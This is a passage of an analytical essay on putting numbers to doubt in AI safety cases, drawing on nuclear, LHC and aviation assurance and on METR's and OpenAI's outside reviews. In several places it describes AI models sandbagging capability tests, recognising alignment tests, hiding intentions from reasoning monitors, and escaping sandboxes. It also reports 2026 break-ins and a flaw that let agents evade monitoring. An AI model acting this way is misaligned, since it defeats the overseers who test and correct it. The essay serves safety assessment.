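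Barrett and colleagues ran into difficulty at the third stage. The developer in the template plans to deal with novel attacks by watching for them. Their defeater for this plan is that some new kinds of attack in the past went undetected for many weeks. If some of that doubt remains, the developer has to assess the risk from attacks that monitors notice late, and nobody can say how much damage an attack will do before anyone has imagined it. Barrett and colleagues suggest arguing instead that society could absorb such an attack and recover, which would lower P(X|¬A) but not P(¬A).

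### Language models as the experts

Every claim that rests directly on evidence needs a probability. Some claims are easy to judge, such as whether a test score was below the apprentice's. Others are forecasts, such as whether executives would take a profitable model offline within a day. Barrett and colleagues had no panel of human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave the copies 40 different roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and ran them through the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise. The panel stopped when the standard deviation of its estimates fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure gave more weight to the virtual experts whose answers had varied least.

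They first tried the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, about events after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the website's, meaning they more closely matched how often things happened, even though the human forecasters could sometimes draw on six months more news. The panel also tended to disagree more on the questions it got wrong. That would make disagreement a useful warning, but the tendency fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

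They then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyber template was to be upheld. The panel gave 73% to the worry that attackers' own datasets would undermine the evaluation and 71% to the worry that cyber risks would outpace monitoring. Five others got 62% to 69%. The panel gave only 19% to the worry that the model would scheme and get round fine-tuning.

Repeating the process ten times changed the answers by only four to seven points, which Barrett and colleagues count as an advantage over human judgement. This consistency makes the figures reproducible, but it is little evidence that they are right. Fifty copies of one model share the same blind spots, and seven quite different worries received nearly the same score, which looks more like a stock answer to whether a worry is plausible than seven separate estimates. The calibration test doesn't show whether the figures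 are right either, because it used world events with known outcomes, and nobody has a set of resolved safety-case defeaters to test against.

If the eight defeaters were independent and any one of them were enough to defeat the case, the panel's figures would imply about a 0.03% chance that none of them holds. Barrett and colleagues do not conclude that the case fails, since they expect a developer to deal with most of these defeaters by doing more work.

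### Sum of doubts and product

Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to combine probabilities. In the product method, the confidence in a claim is the product of the confidence in each part that supports it. In the "sum of doubts" method, the reviewer adds up the doubts (one minus the confidence in each part) and subtracts the total from one. If the total is more than one, the confidence is zero.

Barrett and colleagues applied both methods to the claim that the developer would detect a novel attack and take the model offline within seven days. This fragment of the safety case has seven parts: three claims based on evidence, a side-claim for each, and the side-claim that there are no delays in between. They made up a confidence for each part, from 60% for detecting attacks within a day to 90% for revising the safety case in time. The doubts add up to 150%, so the first method gives a confidence of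 zero, while multiplying the confidences gives about 17%.

They then worked backwards. For the whole fragment to deserve 95% confidence, with the doubt spread evenly, each of the seven parts needs about 99.3%. Either method gives this answer:

- sum of doubts: 1 − 7 × (1 − p) = 0.95, so p = 99.29%
- product: p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 99.27%

Barrett and colleagues think confidence this high would be very hard to get for any part of the fragment, especially the forecasts. Confidence in the whole safety case would be lower still. If the case consisted of ten fragments like this one, all of them necessary and each with 95% confidence, the product method would give the whole case only 60%.

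The two methods rest on different assumptions about how the parts are connected. The product is correct if the parts are independent, meaning that one part's failure doesn't change the probability that the others fail. In practice, the monitoring, revision and shutdown may depend on the same people and budget. If the parts tend to fail together, the chance that everything works is higher than the product, though no higher than the confidence in the weakest part. If they fail together less often than independent parts would, the chance is lower than the product. It is lowest when no two parts ever fail together, and the chance of failure is then the sum of the doubts about each part.

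Barrett and colleagues mistakenly list independence as an assumption of the sum of doubts too. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) states that the method also applies when claims are correlated. However the parts are connected, the chance that at least one fails is never more than the sum of their separate chances. A reviewer who knows nothing about the connections can therefore still put limits on the confidence in the fragment. With the invented numbers, it lies between zero and 60%. With 99.3% for every part, it lies between 95% and 99.3%. Independence therefore matters much more when the doubts are large than when they are small.

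A more serious weakness of both methods is that they treat every part as necessary. In the fragment, if staff revised the safety case in three days instead of five, the shutdown could take longer than planned and the developer could still meet the seven-day limit. Both methods also penalise thoroughness, because a developer who states a hidden assumption adds another doubt to the calculation and gets a lower score than one who leaves it unstated. Barrett and colleagues report that Assurance 2.0 allows manual adjustments to correct for this, but these are subjective. A reviewer can also correct for it by adding the missing assumption, with its own doubt, to the other developer's case.

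The calculation is more useful for deciding what to work on. When Barrett and colleagues assumed that the developer had eliminated the defeater about attacks going unnoticed, confidence in the fragment rose from 17% to 25%. Eliminating the one about executives ignoring the shutdown procedure raised it only to 20%. These comparisons depend much less on the exact inputs than the 17% does.

### A worst-case rule from nuclear software

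Engineers had already faced the problem of combining a claim with doubt about it. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station has software meant to shut the reactor down in an emergency. The safety case originally required it to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands (occasions when it has to act), but experts couldn't agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would do, partly because the plant could rely more on a simpler backup system. At one stage, people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of one in 10,000, they could treat one in 1,000 as certain.

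Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out when such reasoning is justified. Suppose an expert has a doubt x that the probability of failure is below some bound y, so that the confidence is 1 − x, and can say nothing more. The worst case consistent with this belief puts the failure probability at exactly y if the claim is true, and at 1 if it is false. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most

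y × (1 − x) + 1 × x = x + y − xy

If an expert is 99% sure that the system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, the doubt x is 0.01 and the bound y is 0.00001. The formula gives 1.001%, ten times worse than the one in 1,000 that the informal reasoning would allow. To claim one in 1,000 from a belief that the rate is below one in 10,000, the expert would need 99.91% confidence in that belief. Because x and y play the same role in the formula, the worst-case figure can never be smaller than the doubt, however low the bound.

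This is the collider formula with different letters. The doubt x is P(¬A), the bound y is P(X|A), and the 1 that multiplies x is P(X|¬A). Bishop and colleagues in effect assume that the system is certain to fail if the argument is wrong.

They regard the rule as too severe to be useful on prior belief alone, but a little successful operation softens it a lot. A system that fails every time would fail on the first demand, so one success rules out the worst case. The table gives their upper limits on the chance of failure for an expert whose claim is that the system fails less than once in 2,000 demands (0.05%):

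| Demands without a failure | Expert 90% confident | Expert 99% confident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.05% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.30% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 0.085% |
| 50 | 0.13% | 0.057% |
| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.050% |

The limit never falls below the 0.05% in the original claim, however many successes there are, unless the expert also gives some probability to the system having no faults. For example, an expert who is 99% confident in the claim and thinks the system is 90% likely to be fault-free can claim a limit of about 0.003% after 1,000 successes.

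The Sizewell engineers tested their software this way after the reactor was licensed, and the results supported a failure probability of one in 1,000 with high confidence. Bishop and colleagues say such evidence requires test demands that resemble real ones and testers who notice every failure. AI developers have trouble meeting either condition. A reactor's protection system also does the same job every year, whereas a year without an AI catastrophe is weaker evidence about the next year if the models and the people misusing them have changed.

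### The risk if the argument is wrong

Assuming that P(X|¬A) is 1 is far too pessimistic for AI catastrophes, though it makes sense for a reviewer who has no idea what happens after an argument fails. If 13.8% of safety arguments were flawed, a figure derived below, and every flaw led to a catastrophe, twenty releases would have a 95% chance of producing at least one catastrophe. Developers have released more than twenty frontier models without a catastrophe, and they rarely wrote careful arguments for the early ones.

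The incidents of 2026 are better evidence, because a safety assumption definitely failed in each one. There were eight such failures, none of them catastrophic: the Hugging Face attack, the four break-ins by Claude models, Claude Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests, and the two other escapes from OpenAI's sandboxes.

If each of the eight failures had a 31% chance of leading to a catastrophe, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of them did. We can therefore rule out very high values of P(X|¬A) with reasonable confidence, but eight incidents are too few to tell whether it is 10%, 1% or one in a million.

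These incidents are also a biased sample, because they leave out flawed arguments that had no visible consequences. Including those would lower the estimate. But the models involved don't seem to have had harmful goals. A model that did, or a criminal using the same abilities, would presumably have done more damage. Nobody can count a catastrophe they didn't survive, which undermined the early collider arguments. This matters little here if X means 1,000 deaths, but it would matter a lot if X meant the end of humanity.

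With so few cases to count, a reviewer can instead ask what else would have to go wrong after the argument failed. Suppose an inability argument about hacking is flawed because the model is more capable than the tests indicated. For a catastrophe to happen within the year, three more things might be needed. Someone willing to cause mass deaths has to try it with this model (say 20%), the developer's refusals, monitoring and account bans have to fail (25%), and the attack has to kill at least 1,000 people instead of causing expensive but recoverable damage (20%). Multiplying these gives a 1% chance of catastrophe if the argument has this flaw. All three figures are guesses, but someone who disagrees with the 1% can say which one they dispute.

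Some flaws defeat more than one of these protections. If the tests understated the model's abilities because it was hiding them, it may also be good at hiding things from the monitors. If the safeguards were certain to fail, the result would rise from 1% to 4%. When one cause is behind several doubts, the doubts overlap, so P(¬A) in the error term is smaller than the product method suggests. But P(X|¬A) is larger, because whatever made the argument fail has also weakened the safeguards.

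P(X|¬A) also rises with capability. A more capable model attracts more ambitious attackers, gets past more safeguards and does more damage when it succeeds, so each of the three guesses would increase. If each doubled, P(X|¬A) would go from 1% to 8%. A reviewer therefore can't reuse the figure for the next model, and harmless incidents from 2026 will be weaker evidence about 2027 models.

For an alignment argument, P(X|¬A) depends heavily on what kind of misalignment the assessment missed. In the earlier illustration with two kinds, a clean assessment left a 2.1% chance of misalignment, of which only about 0.05% was the pervasive kind. If a pervasively misaligned model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and one that misbehaves only in rare situations has a 0.5% chance, the pervasive kind contributes about a third of the error term, despite making up only about one-fortieth of the probability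 of misalignment. A reviewer who multiplied the 2.1% by a single intermediate probability of catastrophe could easily miss how much of the risk comes from the pervasive kind.

### A combined example

The earlier sections suggested ways to put numbers on three doubts about an inability argument. A reviewer might allow 1% for an error in the analysis, which is the bottom of the range from past research, 5% for a route to harm that nobody tested, and 8.3% for abilities that elicitation failed to bring out, which was the result for a safety margin of four. None of the three is a measurement, and the 5% is simply a guess. If they are independent, the chance that the argument has no flaw is

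0.99 × 0.95 × 0.917 = 0.862

so the chance that it is flawed is about 13.8%. With the 1% risk if flawed, the error term is

0.138 × 0.01 = 0.00138

or about 1.4 in a thousand. If the developer's report put the risk at one in a million, the reviewer's estimate would be nearly 1,400 times higher, and almost none of it would come from the report's own figure.

Assuming that the flaws are independent hardly affects this answer. If no two flaws could occur together, the doubts would add up to 14.3% and the error term would be 1.43 in a thousand. If the flaws always occurred together, P(¬A) would be 8.3%, the largest single doubt, and the error term would be 0.83 in a thousand. So for a reviewer who accepts the three doubts and the 1%, the error term is at least 0.83 in a thousand, however the flaws are related.

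The other number matters much more. The table gives the error term, in chances per million, for different values of P(¬A) and P(X|¬A):

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if flawed 0.01% | Risk if flawed 1% | Risk if flawed 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 5 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 13.8% | 14 | 1,380 | 13,800 |

Uncertainty about P(X|¬A), the risk if the argument is flawed, doesn't justify using a small value. A reviewer who can't decide between two columns should average them, weighted by how likely each is, and the average is usually close to the higher one. Someone who thinks 0.01% and 10% are equally likely should use about 5%. Someone whose best guess is 1%, but who sees a 10% chance that the right figure is 20%, should use 2.9%.

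A single value also hides differences between the three flaws. If an error in the analysis carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, an untested route 3% and an elicitation failure 1%, multiplying each by the probability of that flaw gives 10, 1,500 and 830 in a million. An elicitation failure is the most likely flaw, but most of the risk comes from the untested route, so a developer would do better to look for missing dangers than to widen its safety margin. The three products add up to about 2.3 in a thousand, a slight overestimate because the sum counts cases with two flaws twice.

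Anyone reporting the result has to specify that the 1.4 in a thousand is for one model over the period in the safety case. A company that released ten such models would face about a 1.4% chance of at least one catastrophe. If a catastrophe means at least 1,000 deaths, each release has an expected toll of at least 1.4 deaths. Barrett and colleagues advise telling decision-makers how likely harm is rather than how likely it is to be avoided, because people take more risks when they hear the latter. On that advice, the result should be reported as "a 1.4 in a thousand chance of mass deaths" rather than "safe with 99.86% probability", although both describe the same estimate.

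### What a claim of one in a million would need

For the case to support a risk of one in a million, the error term has to be below one in a million. If P(¬A) stays at 13.8%, the risk if the argument is flawed must be under about seven in a million. No track record could establish this, because by the rule of three it would take more than 400,000 flawed safety cases without a catastrophe. The developer would need a separate reason to think that the model was nearly harmless even if the argument failed, as the physicists at Brookhaven had for strangelets.

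If the risk given a flaw stays at 1% instead, the chance of a flaw must be under one in 10,000, or about one in 30,000 for each of the three doubts if it is split evenly. The doubt about errors in the analysis is already 1%, a hundred times the allowance for all three. A developer could also lower both numbers, for instance by getting the chance of a flaw down to 1% and the risk given a flaw down to one in 10,000. This is the most realistic of the three options, though it's still well beyond what anyone has demonstrated. The imaginary safety case with a limit of one in ten million a year would need a risk ten times lower still.

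If a safety case can't support a risk as low as one in a million, that doesn't show the risk is higher, and the model may be harmless. The estimate describes the risk a reviewer can justify on the evidence, so it can fall by a factor of a thousand without any change to the model.

### Dropped pencils and doubts about the method

Ord and colleagues consider the objection that if no argument is ever certain, nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so the method forbids everything. They reply that nobody knows of a way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two tiny risks cancel out.

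This reply works less well for AI models because developers themselves describe how a model could cause mass deaths, so the possibilities on the two sides aren't symmetrical. But the pencil example does show that the error term leaves out the risk without the release. A decision about a release depends on the difference between that risk and the risk with the release. If criminals could do the same damage with a rival's model, withholding this one would prevent little. If the model would help defenders find weaknesses first, withholding it has a risk too. A developer can fairly make these arguments, but they concern the alternatives to release, so they need their own estimates and don't strengthen the safety case.

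The method allows small probabilities. Ord and colleagues cite a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that nobody could run a lottery if people couldn't correctly estimate probabilities below one in a million. People can estimate a lottery's odds because the argument for them is short and has been tested in a great many draws. A company that releases a spelling checker doesn't need a long safety case either, because P(X|¬A) is close to zero even if every claim about the product is wrong.

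The method also applies to itself, as Ord and colleagues pointed out about their own paper. If a reader gives the 1.4 in a thousand only a 10% chance of being right and otherwise believes the developer's one in a million, the weighted average is still about 140 times the developer's figure. If the 13.8% might really be 5% or 25%, the reviewer uses the average of the possibilities. Further doubt only changes that average, so it doesn't start an endless regress.

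Ord and colleagues also say their method could mislead only if decision theory itself were flawed. That is too strong, because a reviewer can easily put bad numbers into the formula. The formula itself is a rule of probability and can't fail.

### Whether the numbers are worth having

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve proposals for calculating confidence in a safety case. Most of the inventors had offered just a worked example with a plausible answer, and only two had done any empirical assessment. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then varied them while keeping the structure and inputs as close to the originals as possible. For nine of the twelve techniques, they found a case where the answer was implausible. They concluded that the techniques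 need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system, and they worried that the appearance of rigour would lead decision-makers to trust nonsense.

Practitioners seem to agree with them. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one positively.

This criticism is persuasive against using a calculated confidence to approve a system. It has less force against using an error term to question a very low risk estimate, because that use needs less accuracy. In the combined example, the claim of one in a million could hold only if the product of the two inputs were nearly 1,400 times too high. Each input could be 30 times too high and the claim would still fail. But a regulator willing to accept a risk of two in a thousand shouldn't approve the model on the basis of a calculated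 1.4 in a thousand, since a modest underestimate of either input would put the risk over the limit.

Bloomfield and Rushby, who created Assurance 2.0, have different doubts. They want a safety case to be so well supported that no credible new information would change the decision, and they judge this by logic and by deliberately looking for defeaters. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of SRI slides on software for the method, states that nobody should base overall decisions on probabilistic doubt. Assessors use it to find the weak parts of an argument, compare arguments and assess residual risks.

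Bloomfield and Rushby have also stopped recommending the product and the sum of doubts for general use. Both rules give very low confidence for any large case, and their results depend little on how the argument fits together. Two claims may support a third by covering different situations or by showing the same thing in different ways, and in the second case having both should raise confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby's new method uses a different formula for each arrangement. The old rules still give valid limits when any one of several doubts could defeat the argument, as in the combined example, but they overstate P(¬A) when a second argument could still support the claim if the first failed.

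A number is still useful when a case is logically sound and has survived every challenge, because the judgement that no credible doubts remain is itself sometimes wrong. If it is wrong one time in a hundred, that matters far more than a claimed risk of one in a million. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their approach doesn't produce certainty, and that someone has to set a threshold that balances confidence against cost. They give two examples of what can go wrong. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American officials interpreted "fair chance" in different ways. Before the Challenger space shuttle broke apart in 1986, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the danger, although engineers were seriously worried about the seals in cold weather.

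Anthropic's "very low" can be misunderstood in the same way as "fair chance". If a developer also gives a number, the doubts behind it and the risk it assumes if the argument is wrong, reviewers have something definite to dispute. The Challenger example is a reason to keep the engineers' objections next to the number, and to treat any unanswered objection as a defeater even if the estimated risk is low.

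## Raising the confidence a safety case can warrant

A developer whose safety case can't support a low enough risk can try to reduce P(¬A), the chance that the argument is flawed, or P(X|¬A), the risk of catastrophe if it is. Collecting more of the same evidence often reduces neither by much. If nobody is sure that the tests resemble real use, running twice as many doesn't reduce that doubt. Engineers in other industries often add another argument for the same claim, built on different assumptions.

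### Three arguments about black holes

Ord and colleagues criticised the safety assessment of the LHC but praised the structure of Giddings and Mangano's analysis of black holes. The analysis contains three arguments, and each one after the first assumes that the earlier ones have failed.

Giddings and Mangano began with the standard view that a tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation. Several physical theories predict this. But other physicists had proposed using accelerators to test whether Hawking radiation exists, and critics asked how anyone could rely on it for safety in the meantime.

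Giddings and Mangano assumed, for the sake of argument, that black holes don't evaporate. Cosmic rays would then have been making stable black holes on Earth throughout its history, without destroying it. The LHC's black holes could still be dangerous, but only if the ones from cosmic rays moved so fast that they passed straight through the planet. An electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth, so black holes would have to lose their charge quickly. Current physics suggests that a black hole that couldn't evaporate couldn't lose its charge either.

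Finally, they supposed that black holes are both stable and neutral, and calculated how fast one would grow. Under some versions of the physics, it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet. Under the others, black holes made by cosmic rays would also destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are extremely dense, but astronomers know such stars have lasted far longer than this would take.

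The evidence from stars is valuable because it doesn't depend on Hawking radiation. The three arguments still share some weaknesses. The last two rely on cosmic rays producing the same black holes as the LHC, and the same two physicists did all the work.

### What a second argument adds

If either of two arguments would be enough to establish a claim, the case fails only when both are flawed:

P(both flawed) = P(first flawed) × P(second flawed | first flawed)

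The example in the previous section had a 13.8% chance of a flaw. Suppose the developer adds an argument that fails 20% of the time, whether or not the original is sound. The chance that both fail is 13.8% × 20%, or 2.8%. But if the new argument fails 60% of the time when the original does, the chance falls only to 8.3%. If the risk of catastrophe after a failure is 1%, the error term drops from 1.4 in a thousand to 0.28 in a thousand in the first case and 0.83 in a thousand in the second.

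Even the better result may be too optimistic, because a fault that defeats both arguments is probably serious. If the risk after a double failure were 4% instead of 1%, the error term would be 1.1 in a thousand, which would remove most of the benefit.

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, worked through a similar problem for safety-critical software. Suppose a set of tests leaves a 10% doubt about a claim even if the assumptions behind the tests are true, and there is a 10% chance that they are false. If the claim counts as false whenever the assumptions are, the total doubt is 0.9 × 10% + 10%, or 19%, and the confidence is 81%. They then added another set of tests of the same strength, with its own assumptions:

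| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% | 89.1% |

Bloomfield and Littlewood use these figures for a special case, but the figures don't meet its conditions. The same formula still follows if we cautiously assume that two sound arguments give no more confidence than one. Confidence then can't exceed 90%, because the tests leave a 10% doubt even when everything they rely on is true.

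A different kind of argument can raise confidence above this ceiling. Bloomfield and Littlewood also combined the tests with a mathematical proof that the software contains no faults, which is conclusive if its assumptions are true. If those assumptions have a 10% chance of being false, independently of the assumptions behind the tests, confidence rises to 98.1%. A developer choosing what to add should therefore look for an argument that would be close to conclusive by itself.

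They doubted that assumptions are ever fully independent. Someone who learns that one assumption was false has reason to think they understand the system less well than they believed, and so to doubt the other assumptions. They also cited a study of measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light, which found that physicists were overconfident for more than a century even though many separate groups checked one another's work.

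### Good news that lowers confidence

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models the same situation in more detail. The claim is that a piece of safety software fails less than once in 1,000 demands. One argument is that the software passed thousands of tests, and it assumes the method of judging each result is correct. The other is a proof that the software meets its written specification, and it assumes the specification is right.

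In one example, each argument alone leaves 12% doubt, and the two together leave 4.5%. Multiplying the doubts as if they were independent would have given 1.4%. In another, the tests alone leave 7.4% doubt, and adding the proof reduces it only to 6.2%.

Then they found a case in which the proof made things worse. The expert starts out 80% confident in the claim. Either a successful proof or 10,006 tests without a failure would raise that confidence:

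| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful proof only | 96.6% |
| Successful tests only | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

Adding the proof to the tests raises the doubt from about 0.04% to 3.3%, because a successful proof could mean either that the software is perfect or that the specification is wrong. The expert thinks there is only about a 1% chance that the software is perfect, and imperfect software would almost never pass a proof against a correct specification. The expert initially gave a wrong specification a 0.034% chance, and Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that a proof against a wrong specification always succeeds. Before the proof, the chance that the software was perfect and would pass was about 0.85%, so after a success the chance that the specification is wrong is 0.034 / (0.85 + 0.034), or nearly 4%. The expert also believes that if the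 specification is wrong, the method of judging the tests is almost certainly wrong too, in which case the 10,006 successes are not evidence of reliability.

Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some of these beliefs are odd, and they take no position on whether real experts would hold them. But the reasoning applies to any evidence that looks too good. Suppose a developer's monitor has a 2% chance of being broken, and a broken monitor never raises an alert. A working monitor has a 10% chance of raising no alerts in a month, because even a well-behaved model sets off some false alarms. After a silent month, the chance that the monitor is broken is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1), or about 17%. The developer can find out whether it works by feeding it simulated attacks, as Anthropic did, and checking that the alerts reach a person.

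### Which AI arguments are independent

A safety case for a frontier model might combine an inability argument, an alignment argument and evidence from monitoring. All three can rest on how the same model behaves when someone is watching. A deceptive model could deliberately do badly on capability tests, behave well on alignment tests and keep its intentions out of the reasoning that monitors read.

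Two arguments in a safety case can fail together without anybody making a mistake. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the company and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained o3 and o4-mini to consult a set of rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might have affected these results, and that the work relied on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning. A developer who cited this training as one argument and monitoring of the model's reasoning as another would lose both if the reasoning were misleading.

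Other kinds of evidence depend less on the model's cooperation:

| Evidence | How it fails | Could a deceptive model defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary capability tests | Weak elicitation or sandbagging | Yes |
| Capability tests after fine-tuning on correct answers | Training doesn't bring out the ability | Less easily |
| Alignment assessments | The model recognises the tests | Yes |
| Monitoring of the model's reasoning | The reasoning hides the intention | Yes |
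| Records of what training rewarded | The misalignment left no trace there | Not by its behaviour in later tests |
| Sandboxes and limits on access | A weakness in the software | Only if it is capable enough to escape |
| Obstacles outside the company, such as getting hold of materials for a weapon | Attackers find a way round | Mostly not |

An argument is therefore best combined with one from a different part of this table. For biological weapons, a developer could combine tests of the model's knowledge with evidence about the physical obstacles that a criminal would still face. A sandbox works well alongside an alignment argument, since it holds regardless of the model's goals. It is a poor match for an inability argument about hacking, because a model that is better at hacking than the tests indicated is also more likely to escape the sandbox.

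The LHC analysis also suggests how to test the second argument. To estimate how often monitors fail when the inability argument is wrong, a developer has to test them against a model, or people playing its part, with more ability than the safety case says the model has. Tests that assume the developer is right about the model's abilities don't measure this failure rate.

### Evidence from before the final tests

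Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think that developers gather evidence for AI safety cases too late. In many of these cases, the argument that a model is safe to release is that the developer tested it and found nothing seriously wrong. They say this would not be enough in aviation, where engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and flying it without a crash is only one part of the argument.

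Feakins and colleagues also object that the cyber template rests its claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks directly on evidence, without explaining why the evidence supports it. They think Hilton and colleagues' proposal for separate safety cases at separate stages, such as pretraining, would hide how decisions at one stage affect another. They read the same work as suggesting that a company's safety culture matters only for weak models, and they disagree. They argue that the more capable and opaque a model is, the more it matters that a careful organisation runs it.

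Their alternative is a safety case that starts before training and continues until the developer retires the model. The developer identifies hazards, removes those it can, reduces the others, and records who accepted the remaining risk. Their sketch of such a case covers two hazards: a model that only pretends to be aligned, and one that can help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. For each, the developer must give evidence about controls during development, at release and afterwards.

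This would provide some of the independence that AI safety cases lack, because a record of design decisions doesn't depend on how the model behaves in its final tests. The comparison with aircraft is weaker than it looks because engineers know from long experience which design decisions make an aircraft safe, and nobody has comparable knowledge about training a frontier model. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods from older industries to struggle with AI.

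One of their examples also shows how easily two controls can share a weakness. To reduce the risk that a model helps with weapons, they suggest training it on human feedback and then, because that is imperfect, training it to reason about safety rules. Both methods are meant to change what the model is willing to do, so a user who gets it to ignore its training may defeat both. Filtering weapons information out of the training data, which they mention elsewhere, would complement human feedback better.

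### Replication and hostile reviewers

Ord and colleagues think having other people repeat the calculations is the most effective way to remove many kinds of error. They think this and similar methods could often reduce the chance of an error by several orders of magnitude.

That is plausible for calculations, but in the previous section's example the chance of an error in the analysis was only 1%, against 5% for an untested route to harm and 8.3% for hidden abilities. If replication caught nine in ten errors in the analysis, the chance of a flaw would fall only from 13.8% to 13.0%. Finding and closing half of the untested routes would reduce it to 11.5%. The effect on risk would differ even more, because in that example an untested route had a 3% chance of leading to a catastrophe and an error in the analysis only 0.1%. Replication would remove about 9 in a million from the error term, and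 closing half the untested routes would remove about 750 in a million.

Replication also protects only against mistakes the two teams don't share. Bloomfield and Littlewood describe a two-part argument in which separate teams assess the same evidence without communicating. This can catch a slip in reasoning, but if a model sandbagged in the tests, both teams will be working from the same misleading scores.

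Someone has to look for the dangers that a safety case misses. Ord and colleagues recommend that a "blue" team make an objective assessment while a "red" team tries to demonstrate a risk, and that the two criticise each other's work over several rounds. Clymer and colleagues suggested that regulators read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence has already considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. The rejection is a reason to study what went wrong, but it doesn't show that paying people to attack a safety case is a bad idea.

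The value of a hostile review depends on its detection rate. If reviewers would find 70% of the serious flaws in a case and they find none, a 13.8% chance of a flaw falls to 4.6%. If they would find only 30%, it falls to about 10%. Nobody has measured this rate for AI safety cases, but a developer could do so by planting errors in a copy of its case, much as it plants flaws in models to test its auditors. Telling reviewers that their misses will be counted would also give them a reason to keep looking.

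### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, and its conclusions have not always been favourable. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by these models was very low but not negligible, and that this would also hold for future models within certain limits. METR saw unredacted drafts and agreed about the risk.

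METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February and one that Anthropic sent on 3 March. It published both reviews, explained how they differed, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places.

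A review in May went further. Anthropic had claimed that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) states, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The quote is from the updated review, which METR wrote in anticipation of changes to the public report. METR still recommends consulting the original review, because it assesses the report as Anthropic first submitted it.

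In the terms of the formula, METR found that the argument did not establish P(X|A), but it did not claim that the risk was high. A reader should treat this gap as an open defeater until Anthropic repairs the argument. The outside review produced a criticism that a developer's own staff may find hard to write. Publishing both versions is also useful, because a reader who sees only a corrected report cannot tell how many errors it once contained.

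METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report in October and November. Such a review can establish more when the reviewers have access to non-public material, which Anthropic gave METR for the review in May. Reviewers who see only the published report can find gaps in the reasoning, but they can't tell whether the evidence is as Anthropic describes it.

### The terms of outside assessments at OpenAI

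OpenAI tried giving outside evaluators closer access in 2026, when METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to attack its internal monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

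The terms limited what the public could learn. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

The companies covered by METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve its publication. METR called this an improvement on earlier arrangements, but added that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

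On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they would get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. thezvi describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
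- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors missed. A broader assessment of the monitors depends on further agreement.
- Transluce, which will have six weeks, will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

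Apollo's task most closely resembles the review of a safety case, because it consists of four claims that could be false: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If the last claim is false, the evidence for the two before it is much weaker, since a model might have planned subversion without leaving any readable sign, so Apollo should probably test that claim hardest.

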